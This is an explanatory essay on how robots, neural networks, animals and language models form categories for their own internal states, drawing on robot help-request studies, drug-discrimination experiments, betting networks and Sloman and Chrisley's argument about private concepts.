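# Interpreting the Concepts That Learning Systems Form for Their Own Internal States

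## What it means for a machine to have concepts of its own states

People sort their own states into categories and have words for many of them, such as tired, sure, lost and hungry. A machine that learns from reward may also come to treat some of its internal states as similar and act on that similarity, without anyone having chosen or named the categories. These are self-state categories. Philosophers have disagreed since at least 2003 about whether anyone outside the machine could understand them, and research on human self-monitoring, animal behaviour and neural networks is now relevant to the question.

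In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a network in simulation to decide when a robot should carry on alone and when it should call on a remote operator. They then ran it on a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, which explored outdoor ground while an operator watched remotely. The network takes in a map of the ground nearby and the robot's recent history (its speed, how much new ground it has covered, and how long since it last asked for help). It compresses these inputs into a list of numbers, z. It uses z to compute one score for carrying on alone and another for asking, and the robot takes the option with the higher score. When the robot asks for help, the operator can put a waypoint on the map, and the robot heads for it.

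The network learned which values of z should trigger a request for help. The researchers attached two labelled outputs to z, which predict how far the robot would get alone and how much a human would help. Requests cluster where predicted solo progress is low, and more so where predicted human help is high. The learned condition is probably close to "stuck, and a person could fix it", but not identical. A program that used exactly that rule, with a threshold of 0.2 on both predictions, explored 218.6 square metres on average in simulation with expert-style operators, against 232.0 for the learned network. A version trained on reward alone, with neither labelled output, explored 220.2, so reward was enough to produce a usable condition for requesting help, even though nobody had named that condition.

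The robot's concept could be of a kind of place (a dead end), a kind of predicament, a kind of operator, or a condition of the robot itself. People may or may not share this concept. The 20 people who supervised the real robot went mostly by what they could see, such as the robot standing still, slowing down or returning to places it had already been. The network receives much of the same evidence, but its concept may not cover the same cases as theirs.

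Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, treat being conceptual as a matter of degree. The most conceptual states are beliefs whose parts can recombine into new beliefs and feed into reasoning, and the least conceptual are more like raw sensations. The robot's condition for asking is near the sensation end, since it leads to one act and combines with nothing else. It still counts as a self-state category in the minimal sense, because the robot uses it to sort its own states and acts on the result.

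### The working parts

An internal state is any condition inside a system that affects what it does next. In a neural network, the most important internal states are activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input. The robot's z is a group of activations. It changes from moment to moment, while the weights learned in training stay fixed.

A monitor is a part of a system that reads some of the system's internal states and passes on a result. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) describes one for a robot arm. A large model turns camera images and instructions into movements, and a much smaller network running beside it decides whether to call for help, based on four measures of how uncertain the large model is about each piece of the movement. In one version, an expert had labeled every step of the recorded runs "needs help" or "no help", so a human had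 already named the category the network learned. The exploring robot has no separate monitor, and the network that processes the terrain also makes the request.

Three more terms describe learning by reward. Reward is a number that scores each step. The exploring robot received +1 for covering new ground, −1 for failing to, between 6 and 11 when it requested help and the help got it moving, and −1 when nobody answered its request but it made progress anyway. The policy is the rule that maps situations to actions. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) write it in *Me, Myself, and π* as π(a|s), the probability of action a in situation s. Value is the reward that the system can expect from here on, the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1 so that later rewards usually count for less.

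Lecture slides by de Font Reaulx give an example of how value changes. A mouse hears a sound and then finds cheese, which carries a reward of 1. The mouse had expected no reward, so the difference between the reward it expected and the reward it got is also 1. This raises the value of the sound, which now predicts cheese. Value matters for self-state categories because it is a number inside the system that represents how things are likely to turn out, which makes it an obvious candidate for a state of "going well".

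Researchers have two main tools for studying a network's internal states from outside. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from the network's activations. Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations and observing what changes. With the exploring robot, a researcher could record z over many runs, train a probe to pick out the moments just before the robot got stuck, then push z in the probe's direction and see whether a request follows. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) found positions in the text where a probe could predict a language model's verdict on its own answer, even though the information there had no causal effect on that verdict. A successful probe therefore shows that information is present, but it takes an intervention to show that the system uses it.

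### Being in a state and representing it

A simpler example is a delivery cart whose battery is running down. The cart is in a low-battery state whether or not anything in it registers this. Its wheels may turn more slowly as the voltage falls, but this response is continuous and doesn't sort voltages into categories. If the cart heads for its dock whenever the voltage drops below some level, it does sort them, because it treats many different voltages the same way. The cart would need something more to represent the low battery as its own, such as a record that it could keep separate from "that other cart's battery is low" and "my gauge is faulty".

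The exploring robot clearly sorts its states, since every z for which asking scores higher falls on one side of a line. Whether it does more than sort them is much less clear. These are internal states, because the robot has only its own activations to work with, but the information in those activations may be entirely about tunnels and obstacles.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make this point about language models. A model uses its own activations to judge whether a film review is positive, but nobody concludes from this that it is introspecting. They also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations passes a threshold. The rule could be very accurate, and its output is in the first person, but it does not monitor the activations as states of the system. They compare this with programming languages,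 where an ordinary program uses the values in memory and a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions.

Kammerer and Frankish use a looser definition, on which a system introspects when it represents its current mental states in a way that it can use to control its behaviour, even if it does not represent them *as* mental states. This definition suits a survey of possible minds, while a stricter one that requires representing them as mental states suits checking a claim that a machine is aware of itself. A system needs only to sort its states to have a self-state category. The further claim that it represents a state as its own needs separate evidence.

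Researchers describe much of this in terms of orders of representation. A first-order representation is about the world or the task, and a second-order representation is about another representation. Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025), in *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, suggest that a second-order representation could carry information such as how noisy a perception is and whether it came from outside or from imagination. In an example from *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* (Shea, Boldt and colleagues, 2014), a group of brain cells represents the length of a line by its average firing rate. The spread of firing rates across the group shows how closely the cells agree, and so how reliable the estimate is. Shea and colleagues treat the spread as just information while only a scientist with electrodes uses it, but as a representation of the estimate's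 reliability once another process in the brain uses it to decide how much weight to give the estimate.

Behaviour alone rarely shows which order is at work. Someone who says "I'm fairly sure I saw a flash" is making a judgement about an earlier judgement, but that second judgement may rest only on how bright the flash was, as Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012) point out in *Metacognition*. Shea and colleagues similarly concede that when an animal declines a hard test, an internal signal of low confidence could trigger the response automatically, through simple reinforcement learning, without the animal having learned what the signal signifies. The robot's requests for help could be explained in the same way.

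A language model can be called "second-order" without having been shown to represent its own states. Kumaran and colleagues start from a first-order account, in which one signal both selects an answer and supplies the confidence in it. Such a system could never conclude that it was wrong if it always gave its top-scoring answer. The researchers had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then judge its own answers. Among the wrong answers, the confidence it had stated helped to predict which ones it would reject (0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the probabilities it had assigned to the words of the answer did not (0.48). This is good evidence against the simple first-order account. Kumaran and colleagues describe the result as a second-order architecture, meaning that the evaluation is partly independent of the process that produced the answer. But checking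 whether an answer fits a question need not involve any representation of the model's own states. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017), the source of their framework, also lists an intermediate kind of model that keeps processing evidence after the decision and can detect errors.

A system with language can also produce a self-report, its own statement about its internal state. Naphade and colleagues distinguish a self-report's accuracy about the model's policy from its accuracy about the model's activations. A model that correctly predicts the next word it will write is accurate about its policy but may still be wrong about its activations. Either kind of accuracy might come from clues available to an outside observer, so researchers are also interested in privileged access, a system's ability to learn about its states from something other than the inputs and outputs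 that an observer sees. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Li proposes a practical test in which the model must explain itself better than a second model that has equal resources and the same access to the first model's inputs and outputs.

### Three ways to share a category

The claim that two robots, or a robot and its operator, have the same concept could mean that their categories share an encoding, an extension or a role. Two systems can match in one of these without matching in the others.

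The encoding is the physical or numerical form in which a system represents the category, such as a direction in its activations. Copying the exploring robot's network onto another Spot gives both robots the same encoding, so a probe that works on one will work on the other. If the second robot's network is instead trained from different random weights, the probe will probably fail, even if both robots ask for help at sensible moments.

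A category's extension is the set of states that fall under it. Jiang and colleagues compared their network with a fixed rule that asked for help when the robot had moved less than four centimetres in twelve seconds, or had gained no new ground in ten. In ten-minute sessions, the fixed rule produced an average of 17.0 requests and the network 10.7, so their categories almost certainly have different extensions. A strict comparison would run both on the same recordings and would need a way to match the states of one system to those of the other, since the fixed rule has no z. Researchers usually match states by the situations that produce them, though that choice can be disputed.

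A category's role is what brings it into use and what its use causes. Described broadly, the fixed rule and the network share a role, because lack of progress triggers both and both bring in the operator. Kumaran and colleagues report a similar match between Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. In both models, activations just after an answer predict whether the model will go on to reject it, although no direction in one network is literally a direction in the other.

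Whether two states play the same role depends heavily on how finely one describes the role. The learned network takes account of whether a person could help and the fixed rule does not, so a more detailed description distinguishes their roles. States can also share an encoding without playing the same role. If an engineer connects the copied network's requests to a log file that nobody reads, the numbers inside the network stay the same, at least at first, but no help ever comes.

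There are four main views on whether others can share a machine's concepts of its own states. Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley argued in 2003 that some of these concepts get their meaning from their causal role within one system, so no other system can share them. Others reply that a concept must have public criteria for correct use, so a category that only one machine could apply would not be a concept. A more practical view is that the machine's categories may be unfamiliar, but people can learn them from examples and correction, as they learn new words. A fourth possibility is that different learners converge on the same categories, which would leave less to translate than the other views suppose.

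None of the four requires the machine to be conscious. Fleming and colleagues treat conscious access as a separate dimension from both the order of a representation and the order of a behaviour. Even in people, conscious access does not always accompany the other two. For example, Shea and colleagues note that people slow down after errors they do not know they have made.

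## How reward teaches a system to sort its own states

The exploring robot learned from reward when to ask for help, and the process is simple enough to work through by hand.

A signal inside a system varies from one occasion to the next, and the same action brings more reward at some values of the signal than at others. Learning makes each action more likely at the values where it has been rewarded and less likely where it hasn't. With enough practice, the system divides the signal's range into regions, each with its own action, and the boundaries lie where the best action changes.

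### Where the boundary falls

Suppose an agent has probability p of answering a given question correctly, and an internal signal encodes p. The agent receives a reward of +1 for a right answer, −c for a wrong one, and 0 for deferring to somebody else. The expected reward for answering is therefore p − c(1 − p), which is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c).

| Cost of a mistake, c | Answers when p exceeds | Average value of answering at p = 0.8 | Best action at p = 0.8 |
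|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.6 | answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 | answer |
| 9 | 0.90 | −1.0 | defer |

If we call the states in which the agent defers "unsure", a state with p = 0.8 counts as "sure" after two of these trainings and "unsure" after the third. All three agents could encode the signal in exactly the same way, but their categories would cover different states.

The agent can learn when to answer without being given the formula, or even p and c. It could keep a running estimate, Q, of the reward for answering at each value of the signal, and after each attempt move Q a tenth of the way towards the reward r it received: Q ← Q + 0.1(r − Q). Where the agent is right 80% of the time, Q will hover around 0.6, 0.2 or −1.0, depending on c, and the agent answers wherever Q is positive. The signal could also be the margin by which one answer beats the next instead of a probability, as long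 as a bigger margin usually goes with being right.

Luck can shift the boundary. An agent that always takes the better-looking option stops learning about answering as soon as it starts to defer. Suppose c = 3 and p = 0.8, Q starts at 0, and the agent answers unless Q is negative. A mistake on any of its first four attempts pushes Q below zero, and it never answers in that state again. The chance of such a mistake is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, so more than half of such agents would treat as "unsure" a state in which answering earns more reward on average than deferring. Engineers usually prevent this by making the agent occasionally try the other option at random.

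The number of categories depends on the actions available. Suppose c = 9 and the agent can also give a hedged answer, which earns 0.5 when right and loses 1 when wrong. Deferring is then best when p is below 0.67, hedging is best between 0.67 and 0.94, and a plain answer is best above 0.94. The extra option has created a category that might be called "fairly sure", although the signal is the same as before.

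"Sure" and "unsure" are an observer's words, and they only roughly describe what the agent has learned to detect. It detects whether answering is worthwhile, which depends on both the chance of being right and the penalty for being wrong. Someone who saw the c = 9 agent defer at p = 0.8 might conclude that it had little idea of the answer, when it would have been right four times out of five. The exploring robot's condition for asking presumably also reflects both probabilities and rewards, since its designers chose how many points useful help would earn.

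### Rewarding animals for telling their states apart

For decades, pharmacologists have rewarded animals for sorting their own internal states, mostly to learn about drugs. In the standard method, drug discrimination, an animal must press one lever after an injection of a drug and another after an injection of salt water. The rats in *Locomotor and discriminative stimulus effects of N-cyclohexyl butylone and N-cyclohexyl methylone* earned a food pellet for every ten presses on the correct lever. They had about 60 sessions of 20 minutes each, and the researchers began testing a rat once 85% of its presses were on the correct lever in nine out of ten sessions.

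The chamber looks the same on drug days and salt-water days, so the rat has to choose a lever based on how the injection affects it. The experimenter can then inject a different drug and see which lever the rat chooses. Repeating this test with more drugs shows which drugs' effects fall within the rat's category, which may not match any category people use.

In *Discriminative Stimulus Properties of Lysergic Acid Diethylamide in the Monkey*, Nielsen (1985) trained four vervet monkeys to tell LSD from salt water. By the end of training they chose correctly about 92% of the time. Nielsen then gave them lisuride, a medicine chemically related to LSD but which doesn't readily cause hallucinations in people. At a suitable dose the monkeys treated it as LSD. They did not treat mescaline as LSD, although mescaline is a hallucinogen. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if the monkeys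 had learned the category "hallucinating", and Nielsen concluded that they might not have been detecting the hallucinogenic effect.

The monkeys had earned food only for telling LSD from salt water, so their training never rewarded them for telling LSD from lisuride. Callahan and Appel (1990), in *Differentiation between the stimulus effects of (+)-lysergic acid diethylamide and lisuride*, rewarded rats for making that distinction, using three levers, one each for LSD, lisuride and salt water. Nine rats learned the task, in 72 sessions on average, and reached at least 92% accuracy in all three conditions. As the dose of either drug rose, the rats pressed its lever more and the other drug's lever hardly at all. The difference in species probably doesn't explain the contrast between the monkeys' and rats' results, because Nielsen cites earlier work in which animals trained on one of these drugs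 against salt water accepted the other as a substitute.

The rats' states evidently carried more information than a two-lever task would have used. Apomorphine, which acts on the dopamine system, sent the rats to the lisuride lever, while quipazine, which acts on the serotonin system, sent them to the LSD lever. When Callahan and Appel gave LSD with a drug that blocks serotonin, the rats pressed the LSD lever less and divided their other choices between the remaining two levers. Callahan and Appel suggest that LSD's serotonin effects normally mask its dopamine effects, and that blocking serotonin revealed them.

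The training dose also affects which doses an animal treats as the drug. In one experiment 24 rats learned to press one lever after 0.08 mg/kg of LSD and another after salt water. One group of eight then stayed at that dose, while the experimenters gradually moved a second group down to 0.02 and a third up to 0.32. The dose needed to draw half of a group's presses to the LSD lever was 0.002 mg/kg for the rats trained at 0.02, 0.012 for those at 0.08 and 0.054 for those at 0.32. At 0.08, the dose on which all the rats had started, the highest-dose group made only 58% of its presses on the LSD lever. This resembles the state at p = 0.8, which counts as "sure" or "unsure" depending on the training. The resemblance isn't perfect, because rats on rising doses may also develop a tolerance, which would weaken the state that the same injection produces. *Role of training dose in drug discrimination*,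 a review covering many drugs, reports that animals typically become more sensitive to a drug when the training dose is lower.

Training dose can also change which other drugs an animal treats as the training drug. Rats trained to recognise 1.75 mg/kg of morphine treated the stimulant d-amphetamine as morphine, while rats trained on 5.6 mg/kg almost never did. *Generalization to Atypical Antipsychotic Drugs Depends On Training Dose in Rats* (2005) reports that rats trained on 1.25 mg/kg of the antipsychotic clozapine treat risperidone and sertindole as clozapine, but rats trained on 5.0 mg/kg do not. Perhaps the faint effect of a low dose teaches an animal to recognise something like "not quite normal", which many drugs can produce. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because animals did not treat d-amphetamine as LSD at any of the three LSD training doses.

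It is hard to say exactly what the animals detect. One of Nielsen's monkeys averaged 43 seconds for its first 32 presses after salt water and 228 seconds after LSD, so it could have chosen correctly by registering how slowly it was moving. Another monkey pressed faster on LSD than on salt water. The two may have learned equally reliable categories from different evidence. Brain measurements could help. Puaud, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of Internal States to Guide Behavior*, linked male rats' use of drug-induced states to activity in the anterior insula, a region that in people helps turn signals from the body into feelings. This association doesn't prove that the rats need the region for the task.

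### Pigeons that reported their drug states

An experimenter can learn something about a rat's state from its lever press, but no other rat uses that information. Lubinski and Thompson (1987), in *An Animal Model of the Interpersonal Communication of Interoceptive (Private) States*, set up an experiment in which one pigeon could use another's report. Three of their five pigeons were reporters. Before each session, a reporter received an injection of cocaine (a stimulant), pentobarbital (a depressant) or salt water. Twenty minutes later, it faced three keys marked S, D and N, for "stimulant", "depressant" and "no drug". Five pecks on the correct key switched on a flashing blue light, during which the bird could get food or water. The reporters took about seven months to become reliable.

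The other two pigeons, the askers, never received drugs. They learned to match each of the three letters to a key for a particular drug. In the full experiment, a reporter and an asker stood in neighbouring chambers with a transparent wall between them. The asker pecked a key labelled "How do you feel?", which lit the reporter's three keys. The reporter pecked the letter for its state. The asker then pecked a "Thank you" key, which displayed that letter on the asker's panel and started the reporter's blue light. If the asker then pecked the key for the matching drug, it got grain.

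Lubinski and Thompson counted only the first exchange of each session, because once a reporter had eaten, it could repeat whatever had worked. Across 40 sessions, each of the three reporters was right at least 90% of the time in each drug state, compared with 33% for guessing. Reporter and asker were both right in 70% to 100% of first exchanges, depending on the bird and the drug, compared with about 11% by chance. The askers couldn't have worked out the answer from a daily pattern, because the three reporters had different injections on any given day.

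The researchers then injected two drugs that the birds had never had, d-amphetamine (another stimulant) and chlordiazepoxide (a sedative). The reporting birds grouped amphetamine with cocaine and chlordiazepoxide with pentobarbital on 23 of 24 first trials. Correct pecks still switched on the light, so the birds could have learned from it on later trials. But the only error came on a bird's second experience of amphetamine, so all three birds classified both drugs correctly the first time they had them. Guessing would produce six correct answers out of six about once in 729 attempts. The birds' categories therefore extended beyond the states the experimenters had rewarded.

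The reports didn't depend on hunger or thirst either. After a day of free food and water, and with the food and water keys switched off, the reporters were still right on 17 of 18 first trials. The blue light still flashed for correct answers, and its long association with food had presumably made it rewarding in itself.

Lubinski and Thompson had in mind the psychologist B. F. Skinner's account of how children learn words for feelings. In that account, adults teach the words without being able to check the feeling, so they sometimes misjudge when to approve. The pigeons were much easier to teach because the experimenters had chosen the injection and always knew the right answer. The experimenters had also chosen the categories, so reward attached three letters to three states that people had already distinguished, whereas the exploring robot's condition for asking was not a category people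 had already drawn.

The researchers did not call the exchange "language" in the usual sense, and saw no reason to credit the birds with complex intentions. In a later article, *Communication and private states* (1993), Lubinski and Thompson attributed some of the simplicity to birds' limited abilities and expected models based on other animals to be richer.

### Networks that bet on other networks

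In the drug experiments, the learned categories are for states caused by injections. A system could also learn to sort states that arise from its own work, such as having probably got something right. Psychologists study this in people by having them bet on their answers, which shows how sure they are without asking them to describe it. GY, a patient whose brain damage left part of his visual field blind, could still say where faint lights had appeared there on 74% of trials, but he bet high on only 18%.

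In *Know thyself*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) built networks to reproduce this result and two others like it. In each model, one network does a task, and a second network takes readings from the first and bets high or low on its answer.

For GY's case, the task network learned to reproduce its input pattern at its output. Fixed connections subtracted each output from the matching input and passed the differences to the betting network. These differences are the task network's error, spread over many units, and the betting network learned to weight them to choose a bet. It learned from labels instead of winnings. The correct bet was "high" whenever the task network had been right and "low" whenever it had been wrong. A perfect learner would therefore bet high whenever the chance of being right was above 0.5, as in the c = 1 case.

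On clear patterns, the 15 networks were correct 80% of the time but bet appropriately on 66% of trials, so they would have done better to bet high every time. When the researchers added noise to the patterns, accuracy fell only to 78.5%, but appropriate bets fell to 48.5%. Pasquali and colleagues treat this as the counterpart of GY's failure to bet on what he could locate.

Their figures also allow a more modest interpretation, in which the noise mainly made the networks bet high less often. On clear patterns, 92% of answers with high bets were correct, compared with 66% of those with low bets. On noisy patterns, the figures were 94% and 72%. The bets therefore distinguished correct answers from wrong ones about equally well in both conditions, but the share of high bets fell from 55% of trials to 31%. The noise was added only after training, so it probably raised the error readings without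 changing the learned boundary. A network in this condition still has usable information about its own accuracy, but it applies a boundary learned from clear patterns.

A second simulation tested whether the betting skill would carry over to new material. The researchers first trained both networks on random patterns. The task network learned only half of the patterns, and the betting network had to bet high when input and output matched. The researchers then wiped the task network, froze the betting network, and briefly trained the task network on strings of letters that followed an artificial grammar. The task network was then correct 72% of the time overall, 81% when the bet was high and 65% when it was low. The betting network had never been trained on letter strings, but its bets were still informative about them. With longer training the task network reached 98%, which left few errors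 for the bets to pick out.

So the betting network had come to represent how closely the task network's output matched its input, for any input. Pasquali and colleagues say that it had "conceptually learned" to judge accuracy independently of the task. That seems generous, because the designers had built in the comparison between input and output, and training only determined how to weight the differences and where to put the boundary. The method also works only because the input contains the correct answer, which is seldom true when a system faces a real question.

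The third simulation, of a card game, is closer to learning by reward. The task network picked one of four decks and learned from wins and losses. The betting network read the task network's internal activations directly and learned to bet high when the chosen card won and low when it lost. When the researchers set the betting network to learn slowly, its bets improved later than the task network's choices, as happens in people. When they set it to learn fast, the two improved almost together. But Pasquali and colleagues argue that this betting network did not represent accuracy. The activations it read represented the decks, so it could bet well by learning which decks tend to win. Reward for good bets did not by itself produce a category of "probably right". However, the card game and the letter task differ in wiring as well as feedback, so the comparison doesn't show that reward was the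 limitation.

Cleeremans has built a larger theory around these models, the radical plasticity thesis. On this view, the brain learns about the world and also learns, continuously and unconsciously, to redescribe its own activity to itself. Pasquali and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn in this way to register whether it fears, hopes for or regrets something, and how sure of it it is. In *Learning to be conscious*, Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues add that a system must learn to care about some of its states more than others to have experiences. The simulations make the claim about learning plausible, at least for betting, but offer little support for the claim about experience. Pasquali and colleagues say plainly that none of their networks is conscious.

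### Sorting without reward

A system can also form categories without reward. Unsupervised learning groups states by how they are distributed, so similar states go together regardless of their consequences. Sloman and Chrisley's example, the self-organising Kohonen network, works this way.

Clustering and reward can sort the answering agent's questions differently. Suppose half the questions are hard, with p close to 0.6, and half are easy, with p close to 0.95. A clustering method that looks for two groups will put the boundary halfway between them, at about 0.78, for any value of c. Reward puts it at 0.50 for c = 1, 0.75 for c = 3 and 0.90 for c = 9. For c = 3 and c = 9, the two methods sort the questions identically, because both boundaries fall between the two groups. For c = 1 they disagree, because answering is the better choice for both kinds of question and reward gives the agent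 no reason to distinguish them.

Categories learned by clustering and categories learned from reward respond to different changes. Suppose an agent's probability of success, p, is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that two clusters meet at 0.5. If the agent then moves to easier work, with p spread evenly from 0.6 to 1, the clusters meet at 0.8. The best boundary for reward stays where it was, because the penalties for mistakes haven't changed. If those penalties increase, the reward boundary moves and the clusters don't. To understand an unsupervised category, an outsider therefore needs to know what the system has encountered, and for a reward-based one, also how the system was rewarded and penalized.

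Real systems often mix the two. In the letter-string simulation, the error patterns formed without feedback, and feedback only taught the betting network what to do with them. The pigeons may be similar, since cocaine and pentobarbital probably produce very different states in a bird before any training, and reward then linked those states to keys. The three-lever rats are better evidence that reward can do more than this. Rats trained only to tell a drug from salt water treated LSD and lisuride as the same, but rats rewarded separately for the two drugs learned to treat them differently. The difference between the drugs was still present in the rats' bodies before the training, though. Language models are a harder case, because they have usually learned many distinctions from text before anyone rewards them.

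### When a threshold becomes a concept

A learned threshold is enough to give a system a category for its own states, but most people would want more before calling that category a concept. The agent that defers when p is below 0.9 uses its category only to decide whether to defer, much as a thermostat uses temperature only to switch the heating on or off.

One way to test whether an agent has learned more than a value for each state is to change the penalty for a mistake. Suppose the penalty rises to 9 for the agent trained with c = 1. If the agent has only a learned value for each state, it will keep answering at p = 0.8, losing 1.0 on average each time, until a mistake changes its estimate. It will then have to make the same mistake at every other value of the signal between 0.5 and 0.9. An agent that represents its chance of being right separately from the penalty for being wrong could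 adjust at all of these values as soon as it learned the new penalty. People often do this. For example, someone who happily guesses in a pub quiz will look up the dose of a medicine without first having to get a dose wrong.

Reuse in a new task is another sign. The betting network showed this to a modest degree, because the boundary it learned on random patterns also worked on letter strings, though it could still use the result only to bet. The pigeons showed a different sort of reuse, extending their letters to new drugs without putting the old category to a new use. A bird that could also use its drug state to choose a safer perch or decline a difficult test would have a category with a much wider role.

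*What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, an article on whether fish feel pain, sets out criteria for a self-report. The response should be arbitrary and learned, unlike a yelp, the animal should use it flexibly as the task requires, and it should serve to inform an observer. The article suggests training animals to use internal states as cues, much as the drug researchers do. The pigeons' letters were arbitrary and learned, and the askers used the information. The reports were less clearly flexible, because a reporter had only one question to answer and three keys to answer it with.

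The experiment also never had a pigeon use the same letter both for its own state and for another bird's. The reporters pecked letters for their own states but never had to act on another bird's letter, while the askers acted on letters but never had a drug state to report.

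## The view that such concepts cannot be shared between systems

In *Virtual Machines and Consciousness* (2003), Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley describe a machine that has developed its own concepts for its own states. They argue that it makes no sense to apply those concepts to any other machine, so no system, whatever its training, could use them for both its own states and another system's. They think there is no fact about whether two machines share such a concept, which is a stronger claim than that the fact would be hard to discover.

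Philosophers use "qualia" for the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. Many people are sure that their qualia are private and impossible to put into words, and some wonder whether another person's red looks like their green. Sloman and Chrisley wanted to explain this puzzlement by showing that a machine with the right design would end up equally puzzled, for reasons an engineer could understand.

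### Virtual machines that monitor themselves

Sloman and Chrisley think of minds as virtual machines that run on brains, and the states they discuss belong to virtual machines. A virtual machine, such as a computer's operating system, is a system of processes that runs on physical hardware but that people describe in its own terms. An operating system can deadlock, meaning that two programs each wait for the other to release a file. The deadlock has real effects, since both programs stop, but an engineer with only a list of voltages would have trouble spotting it. The same kind of deadlock can also happen on very different chips.

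They divide the processes in a human-like mind into three layers. Reactive processes respond directly to what is happening, as when someone snatches a hand back from a hot pan. Deliberative processes consider possibilities, as when someone compares routes to work. Meta-management monitors, evaluates and sometimes redirects all this activity, as when people notice that they have spent an hour on the same worry and turn to something else.

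Self-monitoring in a weak sense is very common. In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, Sloman notes that even a program that checks whether two stored values are equal could be said to introspect, though it uses the result once and then loses it. For non-trivial introspection, he requires a part of the system that observes the rest while both are running and produces lasting, high-level descriptions that the system can use for several purposes. Such a system could register that it was working on a hard problem, or that it was no closer to a solution than before, but it would need categories for its own states.

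An engineer who understands a machine could supply the concepts it uses for its own internal states. "Deadlock", for example, is an architecture-based concept, meaning a theory of how a system's parts work defines it, and anyone who knows the theory can apply it to any system with parts of that kind. Alternatively, the machine could develop its own categories as it operates. Sloman and Chrisley call these architecture-driven concepts. A machine can use them without any theory of how it works, much as people could tell hunger from thirst long before they knew any physiology. On this view, "qualia" is an architecture-based concept because a theory of suitable machines would define it, but the concepts that one such machine uses to sort its own qualia are architecture-driven.

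### How a self-organising classifier works

Sloman and Chrisley's example of a mechanism that could produce architecture-driven concepts is the Kohonen net, named after the computer scientist Teuvo Kohonen. It consists of units arranged in a line or a grid. Each unit stores a list of numbers, its weights, with one weight for each reading the net receives. When a set of readings x arrives, the unit whose weights are closest to x wins. The winner and its neighbours then move their weights w towards x:

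w ← w + αh(x − w)

Here α is the learning rate, and h is 1 for the winning unit and smaller for units further away. Both α and the size of the neighbourhood usually shrink during training, so that the net stabilises.

Suppose two monitors inside a planning machine measure how many options it is considering and how fast its plan is improving, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Three units in a line have weights (0.2, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.4). The monitors read (0.8, 0.2), meaning many options and little improvement. The last unit is closest, at a distance of about 0.22, so it wins. If α is 0.5, it moves halfway towards the readings, to (0.75, 0.3). If h is 0.5 for the middle unit, that unit moves a quarter of the way, to (0.575, 0.425). After thousands of readings, the units will have spread out over the machine's common states, with similar states going to neighbouring units. An observer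 might call the last unit's category "bogged down", but no engineer specified that the net should separate those states from the rest, and no reward was given for doing so.

A unit's category contains every reading that is closer to that unit than to any other, so its boundaries depend on where the other units are. On a single scale with units at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the boundaries are at 0.35 and 0.70. If later learning moves only the top unit, from 0.9 to 0.7, the middle unit's category shrinks from 0.35–0.70 to 0.35–0.60.

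### The argument

Sloman and Chrisley imagine an agent, A, whose meta-management layer uses a classifier of this kind. Call one of its concepts C. Their argument is roughly as follows:

1. A's classifier sorts what A's internal monitors deliver, and doesn't need a theory of how A works.
2. C has meaning for A only through its place among the other concepts in the set.
3. That set comes only from the history of self-organisation in A.
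4. So C has no content independent of A, and it makes no sense to apply C to the states of another agent, B.

The lack of a theory matters because a theory could let other agents share C. If A defined C partly by what causes the state, or by which of A's parts produce it, other agents could look for the same cause or parts. Colour words work this way, since A and B can both learn to call tomatoes red by looking at tomatoes, whatever happens inside each of them. Sloman and Chrisley say that A could use "red" publicly, for the surface of the tomato, or privately, for a state of its own virtual machine, and their argument covers only the private use.

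The Kohonen net illustrates why proponents of this view think a concept depends on the other concepts in its set, and the set depends on the system's history. A category's boundaries depend on the neighbouring units, and the units' positions depend on their starting weights and the readings they have received. A machine that had rarely been in difficulty might have one category for all its difficulties, where another had five.

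Sloman and Chrisley argue that machines cannot share such concepts, however similar their histories. Suppose A and B have the same design and identical histories, so that every number in their classifiers matches. A still cannot sensibly ask whether B is in a state of type C, they say, because A developed C to classify the output of its own internal monitors, and those monitors provide no information about B.

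Sloman and Chrisley do allow A to ask whether B has a concept that is related to B as C is related to A. For the twins, the answer is yes. Engineers could investigate this for machines that aren't twins by comparing what brings each concept into use and what follows from its use. So Sloman and Chrisley hold that science can explain such concepts without being able to translate them. They returned to the subject in a 2016 paper.

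### "Within reach" and moving trains

Sloman and Chrisley describe concepts like C using the term "causal indexicality", which they borrow from the philosopher John Campbell. An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. In *Past, Space, and Self* (1994), Campbell applies the idea to concepts such as "within reach" and "too hot to handle". Whether something is within reach depends on the body of whoever is reaching, but a creature can use the concept without thinking about itself. A monkey that is ready to grab a fruit when it's close enough, and climbs towards it when it isn't, treats the fruit as within reach or out of reach without needing any idea of how long its arms are. Similarly, A can use C without any idea of what in A triggers its use.

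But people often discuss each other's reach. A parent who puts bleach on a high shelf has no difficulty thinking about what a toddler can reach. The parent is asking the relational question that Sloman and Chrisley allow A to ask about B, so calling a concept causally indexical doesn't show that others can't understand it. Sloman and Chrisley could answer that anyone can see arms and shelves, while A has no idea what C detects. This difference is real, but it seems to lie in what A knows. An engineer with A's design might be able to supply that knowledge, and so might A if it could read the design.

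Sloman and Chrisley also draw a comparison with locations in moving frames of reference. Suppose a cup stands on a table in a train travelling at 20 metres per second. Three seconds later, the cup is in the same place according to a passenger, but 60 metres further on according to someone beside the track. There is no further fact about which of them is right. They think that asking whether two people's qualia are the same is a similar mistake. The mistake is hard to notice because the question is grammatical, but nothing determines what "the same" would mean.

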